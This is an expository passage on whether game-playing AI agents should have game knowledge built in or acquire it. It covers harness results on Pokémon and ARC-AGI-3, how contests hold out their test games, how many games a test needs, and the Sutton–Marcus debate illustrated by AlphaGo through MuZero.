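Continual Harness is one of the few harnesses tried on both Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3. It starts almost empty. While it plays, the model writes its own notes, reusable programs and specialised helpers, and a separate model call regularly rereads the record of play and revises them. *Continual Harness* (Karten) reports that on Pokémon Red and Emerald the harness reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-made one, without any tools written for the games.

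That is good evidence that an agent can replace hand-written Pokémon tools with its own, but not that it can do so in an unfamiliar game. Models know the official Pokémon games well from pretraining and now need very little help with some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have both finished Pokémon FireRed with harnesses that showed them only the screen. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games.

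On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Continual Harness scored 20.5%, compared with 8.3% for Hermes, another self-improving harness running on the same Gemini model. About 62% of Continual Harness's actions came from programs it had saved earlier. Hermes also wrote many useful programs but hardly ever saved them, so it often had to write similar ones again.

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 compared with 64. It scored lower because its completed levels took an average of 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness. This difference is partly due to the test rules, which made Continual Harness stop a game if it exceeded five times the baseline on a level but allowed Hermes up to 10,000 actions. But the slow levels added almost nothing to Hermes's score, because a level completed at 15 times the baseline scores less than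 half a percent.

The team made three changes to Continual Harness for ARC-AGI-3. One makes it revise its notes after every completed level and every lost game. None of the changes contains rules of any particular game, but because of them the test does not show how well the Pokémon version would have done unchanged.

### What worked in the hidden contest

The Foundation's contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, provides evidence from hidden games. Entrants have to use models that run on limited hardware without internet access. ARC Prize gave milestone prizes to the top three open-source entries submitted by the end of June 2026.

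Tufa Labs won with The Duck, which lets a small open model write and run Python code, much as the Duke harness does. The team found that its handmade tools lowered the model's performance, and that the gains came from using better models and giving them images as well as text. The third-placed entry had an elaborate system for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but its best run had that system switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the hidden ranking.

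The second-placed entry, Reki, contained some hand-written knowledge. When it had no better basis for choosing where to click, it preferred small shapes in rare colours, which look like buttons. It also stopped clicking on a kind of object if earlier clicks on that kind had changed nothing on that level. The second rule resembles the useful parts of NAIL because it concerns how games respond and depends on what has happened in the current game. The team built Reki so that such features could be switched off one by one, but the prize announcement gives no scores for versions with features switched off.

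Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% in the final results, released in December, as Faisal reports. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the ranking that Kaggle shows during a contest. The entry's agents test ideas about a game with short series of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files for later levels. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, not to any one component.

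Teams designed these systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so they count as domain-specific overfitting under the Foundation's definition. They still did well on games their designers had never seen, using far smaller models than those at the top of the official leaderboard. A harness made for one kind of game can evidently carry over to new games of that kind. It is less clear how much of the winning score came from the harness, because the models also improved during the contest. Running the final models on the same hidden games without their harnesses would show how much the harnesses contributed.

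## How should test games be held out?

Test games should be new to both the agent and its designers, and the designers should get only one final score on them. The test set should also be large enough. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 71 games, and most contests with hidden games have used far fewer.

Contest organisers have kept different kinds of information from designers:

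| Contest | Hidden test games | What designers don't know | What they still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | New ones each year | The rules, until a match starts | The language that describes the rules |
| General Video Game AI | 10 per final test | Which games they will face | The arcade style and the kinds of object |
| Procgen 2020 | 4 | The four games | 16 related games |
| MineRL 2020 | None, only an altered version of one game | What the agent's inputs and actions mean | That the game is Minecraft |
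| ARC-AGI-3 | 110 | The games | The format and 25 examples |

### Rules that arrive with the match

*The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes General Game Playing, a contest for programs that play board games and puzzles. Each program gets the rules only when a match begins and has a fixed time to study them before play starts. The rules are written in a logical language, with statements such as "a player may mark a cell if it is blank and it is that player's turn". The rules of tic-tac-toe take fewer than 50 lines, and those of chess take several hundred.

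Before the 2007 contest, the organisers told entrants only broad categories of game, such as the number of players, according to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007). Organisers also commonly replace the words in a game's description with nonsense words, so an agent's designer can't write a special rule for anything called "king".

Designers can still build in assumptions about board games in general. Genesereth and Björnsson give the example of Cluneplayer, which won the first contest in 2005. It used general rules of thumb, such as leaving the opponent few moves, and played practice games before each match to decide how much weight to give each rule. In the last game of the 2006 contest, a checkers variant with forced moves, it gave heavy weight to limiting its opponent's moves. The best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually with no chance to recapture.

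Later programs relied less on such rules. They evaluated a position by playing many random games from it to the end, which requires only the rules of the game. CadiaPlayer won three contests with this method.

### New arcade games for every contest

Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe the three kinds of game set used in the General Video Game AI competition. Each set has ten games, with five levels per game. Entrants develop their agents on public games. Until the deadline, they can also submit entries to a validation set, where they see a ranking but not the names of the games. After the deadline, the organisers run every entry on a separate test set. Entrants may overfit to the validation games, but those games don't decide the winner.

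Togelius explains that the test games then become public and the organisers write new ones for the next contest. This is practical because a simple description language makes new arcade games quick to write.

Agents do receive some general knowledge. The software gives them each object's type, such as character, portal or resource, so a designer can write a rule like "collect resources" without knowing the game. YOLOBOT, which chooses among several sub-programs to play each game, won four of the eight single-player planning contests between 2014 and 2018. Every contest used new games, so YOLOBOT's design evidently suited games its designers had not seen.

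The contest isn't set up to measure a generalisation gap. The best entry on each game gets 25 points, the second 18 and the third 15, so an entry's total depends on who else took part. Measuring a gap would require each entry's raw scores on both public and hidden games.

### Hidden games for methods that need practice

A learning method has to practise on a game before anyone can test it there, so entrants in the 2020 Procgen contest submitted training code instead of trained agents. The organisers used this code to train an agent from scratch on each game, with 8 million steps of practice (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Entrants could study the 16 public Procgen games but never had access to four new ones, Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone.

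The hidden games' share of the score changed during the contest. Caterpillar alone made up half of the first-round score, and the four hidden games made up half of the second-round score. In the final, all 20 games counted equally, so the hidden ones made up a fifth. The winner of the generalisation track averaged 0.61 on a scale from about 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. These averages don't show whether the winner's lead was as large on the hidden games.

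The final score was also the best of three complete runs. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of s, the best of three is on average about 0.85s above the method's true mean. This inflates every score and favours methods with erratic results. Averaging the three runs would have avoided both problems.

### Disguising a known game

In MineRL 2020, agents played only Minecraft, in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and digs for ever rarer materials. They had to find a diamond. In 2019 the organisers had retrained entries in a version of the game with different textures and rules, but *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that some entrants had still used small hand-shaped routines.

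For 2020 the organisers also disguised the inventory and the actions. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) gives the reason, which was to stop competitors from exploiting the meaning of labels. One neural network, g, turned each inventory or action into 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and a second network, f, turned such numbers back. The organisers trained both networks to minimise the average difference between

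y and f(g(y))

where y is a real inventory or action, until the error was at most 10⁻¹². The agent could therefore still do everything a player can do, but a programmer could not tell which 64 numbers meant "make a table" and so could not write a rule for it.

The contest rules also banned entrants from adding game knowledge elsewhere. For example, entrants could reward an agent for curiosity but not for finding particular objects. They could let it learn when to switch between skills, but they could not write the conditions for switching themselves.

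Guss and colleagues say the disguise completely prevented hand-made features and actions. At least four of the top nine teams instead grouped the actions in recordings of human play into clusters and had the agent choose among the clusters.

The average score of the top nine entries after retraining fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020. The loss of built-in knowledge may be one reason, but teams also submitted fewer entries during the pandemic. The averages are also sensitive to single entries, since the winner alone accounted for half of the 2020 figure.

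The disguise did not cover the picture on the screen, and everyone knew the game was Minecraft. Several teams divided the task into stages, which suits a game where players need one tool to make the next. Guss and colleagues suggest also retraining the same code on a different game in a future contest.

### Private games that differ in kind

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaks, because their screens pass through companies' servers when the ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models. The Foundation shares the fully private games with very few partners. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had about ten public tasks for every private one.

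The Foundation also gave the private games more varied mechanics, which overlap little with those of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that hidden tasks lose their value if they closely resemble public ones. A company could have a model generate tasks like the public ones, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, and repeat this for millions of tasks. The model would then need little or no adaptation to solve the hidden tasks.

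The drawback is that a gap between public and private scores becomes hard to interpret. An agent may score lower on the private games because it overfit to the public ones, because the private games are harder, or because they require different skills. A random baseline can't distinguish between these explanations. The Foundation limited random play to one win in 10,000 tries per level, so the baseline would score close to zero on both sets, apart from some introductory levels.

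If the Foundation also held out some games made in the same way as the public ones, a drop in scores from the public games to this third set would suggest overfitting. Any further drop on the private games would come from their difference in kind or difficulty.

The Foundation also wanted the games to differ from one another, and used program length as a practical test. Let |A| and |B| be the lengths of separate programs that solve two games, and |AB| the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

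|AB| ≤ (|A| + |B|) / 2

Suppose the solutions to two games have 200 lines each and share 150 lines. A joint program needs those 150 lines plus 50 for each game, or 250 in total. That is above the limit of 200, so the games count as distinct even though three-quarters of each solution is the same.

The test rejects little more than near-copies. If the separate programs for two games are as short as possible, a program that solves both can't be shorter than the longer of the two, because it also solves that game. The longer program is at least half their combined length, so the games fail only if their separate programs are equally long and one program of that length solves both. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the test is somewhat stricter in practice. Still, a rule that is useful in one ARC-AGI-3 game may well be useful in another that passed the test.

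### How hidden sets wear out

A hidden test set loses value with use even if nobody leaks a task. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. Its 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019, and four contests had given entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them. Entrants can learn a little about the tasks from each score. For example, an entrant who adds one rule and sees the score rise from 30 to 31 learns that the rule probably solves a hidden task.

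The earlier reasoning about selection implies that the best of 10,000 equally good, independent entries could score up to 21 points too high on 100 tasks. The actual excess was probably much smaller because many entries shared code and ideas.

Chollet and colleagues recommended using one hidden set of tasks for scores during a contest and another for the final result. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each set. They wrote that this eliminates the risk of overfitting to the final set, but that holds only if final scores don't influence later entries. If the same tasks decide the next contest, entrants already know which methods did well on them. The organizers of General Video Game AI avoid this by writing new games.

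Hidden tasks can also lose value when models learn from public ones. One sign of this is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) take this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The code also appears in public tasks, so its use doesn't show that hidden tasks leaked. But if the public and hidden tasks are alike, training on the public ones prepares a model for both. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened deliberately or how much it had raised scores.

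Designers also can't use test games to measure what a new rule adds to an agent that already scores 100% on them. According to *Tycho* (2026), an agent reached that score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games within eight months of the benchmark's launch.

### A test procedure

A research team can test a piece of built-in knowledge without organising a contest:

1. Fix the agent. Save its code, prompts, settings and exact model version, and state which games it is meant for.
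2. Choose the held-out games by a stated rule. For example, draw them at random from all the games in a catalogue that report a score and that nobody on the team has played.
3. Run the full agent, the agent without the knowledge and a random baseline on both the development and the held-out games.
4. Report the score of every version in every game, including crashes and zeros.
5. Test once. If the team changes the agent after seeing the results, it needs new held-out games.

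Large catalogues of games make the second step easier. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) uses two: General Video Game AI, with over 100 arcade games, and Ludii, with over 1,000 board and puzzle games. However, a game from a public catalogue may not be new to a language model, so the team may have to write its own games.

The third step might give these invented scores:

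| Version | Development games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30 | 22 |
| Without the rule | 24 | 20 |
| Random baseline | 10 | 9 |

The rule adds 6 points on the development games and 2 on the held-out ones, so a third of its benefit carried over.

Test conditions should be the same on the public and held-out sets. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 models that ran without a time limit on public tasks but had twelve hours on the semi-private set. With the same allowance of text per attempt, the models left many semi-private tasks unanswered. A lower score in such a test may come from slow hardware rather than overfitting.

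### How many games are enough?

Each held-out game gives one difference, the score with the knowledge minus the score without it. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n games has a standard error of σ/√n.

At the usual 5% level, the team reports an effect if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The team also wants a good chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call power. For 80% power, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold:

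δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ/√n, so n = (2.8σ/δ)²

With a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes (2.8 × 6 / 2)² = 70.6, or 71 games. That standard deviation is realistic, since Golovin's lead over random play varied between games by about 5 points. The table shows the smallest gain detectable with different numbers of games at the same standard deviation.

| Held-out games | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
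|---|---|
| 10, as in a General Video Game AI test set | 5.3 |
| 20, as in the 2018 text-adventure contest | 3.8 |
| 55, as in the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 set | 2.3 |
| 71 | 2.0 |
| 283 | 1.0 |

The figures are slightly too low for small sets, because the team also has to estimate σ from the games. Allowing for this raises the figure for 20 games to about 4.0.

Playing each game more often helps only up to a point. Let τ be the standard deviation of the knowledge's true effect between games, s the standard deviation between runs of one version on the same game, and r the number of runs per version. Then

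σ² = τ² + 2s²/r

If τ is 5 and s is 2.35, running each version once per game gives a σ of 6, and the team needs 71 games. Running each version ten times per game reduces σ to 5.1 and the number of games to 52, but increases the total number of runs from 142 to 1,040. The team needs at least 50 games however many times it runs each version.

Even when the tasks are the same, run-to-run variation matters if a team compares single scores. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that one model's repeated scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so a 5-point difference could be luck.

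Showing that a gain is smaller on held-out games than on development games takes more games than showing that the gain exists, because the gains on both sets are uncertain. Detecting a 2-point drop takes 142 games in each set.

Simple cut-offs can be misleading for the same reason. In 2024 the ARC Prize organisers called a score overfitted if the results on 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks differed by more than 10 percentage points. A method that solves half of all tasks would exceed this limit by luck about 7% of the time, even if both sets were equally hard. One entry scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. That gap is hard to attribute to luck alone, but the organisers also suspected that their sets differed in difficulty.

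### Disclosing built-in knowledge

Readers can judge whether a game was held out only if they know which games the designers used during development. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports the equivalent for its tasks in a "development data disclosure". The designers used 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, and tuned the solver's final settings on those 120. The solver scored 76.11% on the public evaluation tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones.

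The paper cites this small gap as a sign of limited overfitting, but with about 120 tasks in each set, the gap's margin of error is about 11 points. The paper also reports 94.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and says the designers had no exposure to that benchmark. However, ARC-AGI-2's public training tasks include some from ARC-AGI-1, according to the 2025 ARC Prize report, so the designers had probably seen some of the older benchmark. Readers can spot this overlap because the paper names its development data.

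For a game-playing agent, a good disclosure would cover:

- every game the designers used or studied, and what they used it for;
- all hand-written rules, word lists, features, prompts and tools, and where they came from;
- which settings the designers tuned, and how many versions they tried;
- the language model's exact version, and whether the test games were public before its release;
- any information the agent receives that a human player would not see.

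Golovin's disclosure, for example, would list its five fighting verbs, its roughly 70 tagged command patterns and the 20 games used for tuning. For language models, a full disclosure still leaves some doubt. Rodionov notes that a model could recognise an ARC-AGI-3 game from how it looks or behaves, even with the names hidden.

### What secrecy prevents

The main objection to hidden games is that researchers can't study why an agent failed. An average on 55 secret games doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the goal, ran out of steps or crashed. Game-by-game scores showed that the Atari feature set DISCO failed completely in a few games, and the organisers of the text-adventure contest found Golovin's faulty score reader by looking at what Golovin did in particular games.

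People outside the Foundation can make such checks only when the games are public. ARC Prize released 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games. Only 2 of 14 people finished BP35, where the Duke harness did not help, while 6 of 12 finished TR87, where it helped a lot. This fits the earlier evidence that BP35 is unusually hard. Players have also submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games, which helped the organisers find and correct a flaw in the scoring.

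Keeping test tasks secret also limits who can run experiments on them. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) compares several harnesses on public tasks only, because outside researchers can't use the semi-private set for their own experiments. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their configuration on the same tasks they evaluated it on, and that a separate validation set would have been cleaner.

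Organisers can answer much of this objection by publishing the games after the test, as General Video Game AI does. Researchers can then examine every failure, and the next contest uses new games. Replacing the games is expensive if they need careful testing. To produce the 135 games of ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people.

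## Should designers build knowledge in or let agents acquire it?

If an agent will play many games, designers should usually let it learn about particular games rather than build that knowledge in. It is less clear whether they should build in more general assumptions, such as that a game consists of objects. These can help an agent learn a new game far faster, but recent language models seem to have acquired them without anyone building them in. If the agent only needs to play one game, hand-written rules can still be a sensible choice.

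### Sutton's argument for learning

The best-known argument against building knowledge in is *The Bitter Lesson*, by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods are the most effective in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. For example, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

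He accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but argues that it later stops helping and even holds back progress. Researchers who spend time writing knowledge down have less time for general methods, and the knowledge makes programs more complicated and less able to benefit from extra computation.

The argument for letting agents acquire knowledge depends on whether built-in rules limit how much an agent gains from more computation. Suppose a set of rules helps an agent as much as ten times more computation would, and the price of computation halves every two years. On the same budget, a learner without the rules catches up with today's rule-based agent in 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 years. But by then the rule-based agent can use the cheaper computation too, so it stays ahead unless the rules limit how much it gains.

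### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of board-game programs that provide a test, since each had less built-in knowledge than the one before.

| Program | Knowledge removed | Knowledge kept | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | n/a | Human games, hand-made features, rules, board symmetry | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features | Rules, board grid, board symmetry | Go |
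| AlphaZero | Board symmetry, search settings tuned for Go | Rules, board grid, typical number of legal moves | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Board grid, legal moves in the current position | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

All four combine neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. In AlphaGo Zero, the search repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

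Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. The search starts with moves to which the network gives high probability and gradually shifts to those that have produced good results.

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict moves from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0.

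Removing human knowledge achieved less than that result suggests, because the network had also improved. In separate tests, switching to a newer type of network and merging two networks into one each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's final rating, after longer training, was 1,446 points above the 2016 version's. Better network design could therefore explain most of the difference, although Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, mainly credit the new learning algorithm.

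A match against AlphaGo Master was a fairer comparison. Master had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by learning from human games, kept the hand-made features, and played out fast simulated games to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. This supports Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge can hold a program back, though the match doesn't show which of Master's extra components held it back.

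Human knowledge did help at first. A network that Silver and colleagues trained to predict human moves initially played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, which overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero was also slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners.

AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board by training on all eight equivalent rotations and reflections of each position. The next program, AlphaZero, stopped using symmetry, which would be a mistake to assume in chess because pawns move only forward. AlphaZero also used the same search settings for every game, apart from the amount of random exploration (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

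AlphaZero, which did not use the symmetry of the Go board, beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which did, by 60 games to 40. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as AlphaGo Zero. The extra computation may have made up for not using symmetry, so the result doesn't show that built-in knowledge of symmetry was useless.

In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion program with hand-made measures of features such as king safety and pawn structure. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo.

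AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what would happen after each move in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

- s₀ = h(observations) turns what MuZero has seen into an internal state.
- (r, s′) = g(s, a) predicts the reward and the next internal state after action a.
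- (p, v) = f(s) suggests actions and estimates how well the game is going.

MuZero's internal state only has to predict rewards, good moves and results, so it doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. On Atari, it beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 games. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for that method.

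Even MuZero had some built-in game knowledge. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly. On Atari, it repeated each action four times, one of the design choices that Hessel and colleagues replaced.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero's general design remarkable, but points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Only the learning method carried over from game to game, and it needed a great deal of practice each time, including 44 million games of chess.

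### What AlphaZero still had built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They had also supplied convolution, a network design that detects the same pattern anywhere on the board. He describes thinking as a function of four things:

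cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, which is not true of AlphaZero.

Marcus argued that AlphaZero had more built-in structure than DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had neither game rules nor tree search. He inferred that the extra structure partly explained AlphaZero's strength in Go. This inference assumes that DQN would have played Go badly, which is plausible, but he had no test to cite.

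He also expected that handling both board games and Atari would take more built-in machinery than either program had. MuZero later handled both with less game knowledge than AlphaZero, which counts against this prediction. But MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search, which DQN lacked, and the search mattered even on Atari. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version of MuZero trained by a standard method without search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

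Marcus listed ten things designers might build in, including objects, causality, places and paths, what objects can be used for, and the weighing of benefits against drawbacks. In a 2017 debate, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be built in. Marcus admitted that his case for adding such knowledge was weaker than his case that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. He knew of no systematic search for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

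### What people lose without their assumptions

The key-and-door experiment provides some of this evidence for human players. Dubey and colleagues replaced the objects with plain blocks and changed the game in several other ways.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
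| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |

Players took 2.5 minutes longer when plain blocks hid what the objects were, and another 3.4 minutes longer when added decoys also hid where they were. General assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar things behave alike, therefore seem to save more time than specific beliefs such as "keys open doors".

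To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner on a smaller game with similar changes. Most of the changes made no significant difference to it, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its network used convolution, which implicitly treats things that look alike as alike. If they are right, the learner had one of the general assumptions built in, although it was supposed to start with no prior knowledge.

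Assumptions can also hurt. In another small game, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and an agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

The experiment shows how useful assumptions are to a player, but not where an agent should get them. People pick up many of these assumptions in childhood and from other games. Dubey and colleagues recommend either building such knowledge in or finding ways for agents to learn it from earlier experience.

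### An agent that starts with objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built the first option into an agent called EMPA. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that they affect each other only when they touch. It does not know what any particular object does, so it has to work out the rules:

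1. EMPA considers possible descriptions of the game, which specify how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions.
2. It judges each description θ by how well it explains what has happened so far, using p(θ | observations) ∝ p(observations | θ) · p(θ).
3. It explores by bringing together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.
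4. It uses the most probable description to simulate the game and plan ahead. It favours plans that make partial progress, such as picking up one of several diamonds.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 arcade-style games. They took 17 from the General Video Game AI collection, wrote 10 more and made variants of all 27. They also recruited 300 people, with 20 playing each game. People and agents saw only coloured blocks, so they couldn't use pictures of keys or monsters as clues.

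The main measure was learning efficiency, the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 1,000 times in 45 of those. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never won the rest.

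In ablations where EMPA explored at random or lost parts of its planner, it failed about as many games as Double DQN. Its assumptions about objects were therefore not enough without a way to use them to explore and plan.

However, the test strongly favoured EMPA. EMPA was given a list of objects and their positions, and it knew which object it controlled and which were walls, while Double DQN had to learn from images. More importantly, the descriptions EMPA could consider were written in a restricted form of the language used to write the games. In the earlier break-even formula, p is the share of games that suit the knowledge, and the researchers' choice of games made it close to 1. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

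### Are the two sides arguing about the same thing?

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of knowledge. Most of Sutton's examples concern knowledge of a single field, such as the special structure of chess or how the human vocal tract works. Marcus and Tsividis et al. mainly defend assumptions that hold in many games. A designer could reject a list of chess rules and still build in the idea of an object.

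Sutton would object to that too. At the end of his essay, he tells designers not to build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the world's complexity is endless. Marcus's list includes both objects and places, so he and Sutton really disagree here.

Sutton and Marcus disagree less about AlphaZero than they seem to. Sutton counts search, along with learning, as one of the two great general methods, while Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure. AlphaZero's success is therefore evidence for both views. Sutton also mentions without objection that modern vision networks use convolution, even though convolution builds in a symmetry.

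The two sides also use different measures. Sutton is concerned with how good a method eventually becomes as computation gets cheaper, while Tsividis and colleagues count the steps an agent needs in a game it has never played. Cheaper computation alone doesn't reduce that number. AlphaZero could practise on millions of games because chess is easy to simulate, but an agent facing an unfamiliar game has no simulator to practise in, so it has to start with useful assumptions to learn quickly. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that Sutton's general methods keep winning but questions the range of problems for which this is true.

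### What pretrained models change

Pretraining lets an agent bring assumptions to a new game without a designer writing them. This fits Sutton's advice in that a general learning method acquires the knowledge through a huge amount of computation. It also fits Marcus's view that an agent needs a rich starting point. But language models learn largely from human writing, so in this respect they resemble the original AlphaGo, which began with human games, more than AlphaGo Zero.

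The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are a rough test of whether designers must build in general assumptions, because they rely on several basic ideas from Marcus's list. When the benchmark came out in early 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that models could reason well only in fields they already knew a lot about. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra achieved near-perfect scores on hidden games, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view.

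They also suggest that Sutton and LeCun were right that designers don't have to write such ideas in by hand. But they don't show that learning these ideas is efficient, since a language model trains on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

Similarly, the Foundation predicts that the best and most general harness ideas will move into models, and that future general AI won't need "task-specific external handholding". Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this began as an outside addition to OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed the idea into its o1 model. Astra has already written its own harness for NetHack.

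The same paper still describes harnesses as economically valuable, because they let people automate more tasks now. Sutton draws a similar distinction between what helps in the short term and what lasts. A harness designer can therefore expect general features, such as a searchable memory, to become unnecessary once models include them, but tools for a single game may stay useful for longer.

### When only one game matters

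Designers of an agent for a single game can write rules that are correct for that game, as AutoAscend's designers did for NetHack. Stockfish has tables that give the best move in every chess position with six or fewer pieces, and learning cannot improve on those moves.

Hand-written rules are also attractive when practice is expensive. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, which few teams could afford. In some tasks, mistakes during practice can also do serious harm. Marcus gives the example of a young ibex on a cliff, which is better off with a few inborn skills than learning by trial and error, because it could fall. Even Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which may be all that matters to a team with a contest in three months.

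Built-in knowledge doesn't guarantee the best player, since Stockfish lost its match against AlphaZero despite decades of work on computer chess. But designers can combine the two approaches. Silver and colleagues thought that some techniques from conventional chess programs would probably have made AlphaZero stronger. They left these techniques out to study learning through self-play alone, but a team that only wants to win at chess has no reason to exclude them.
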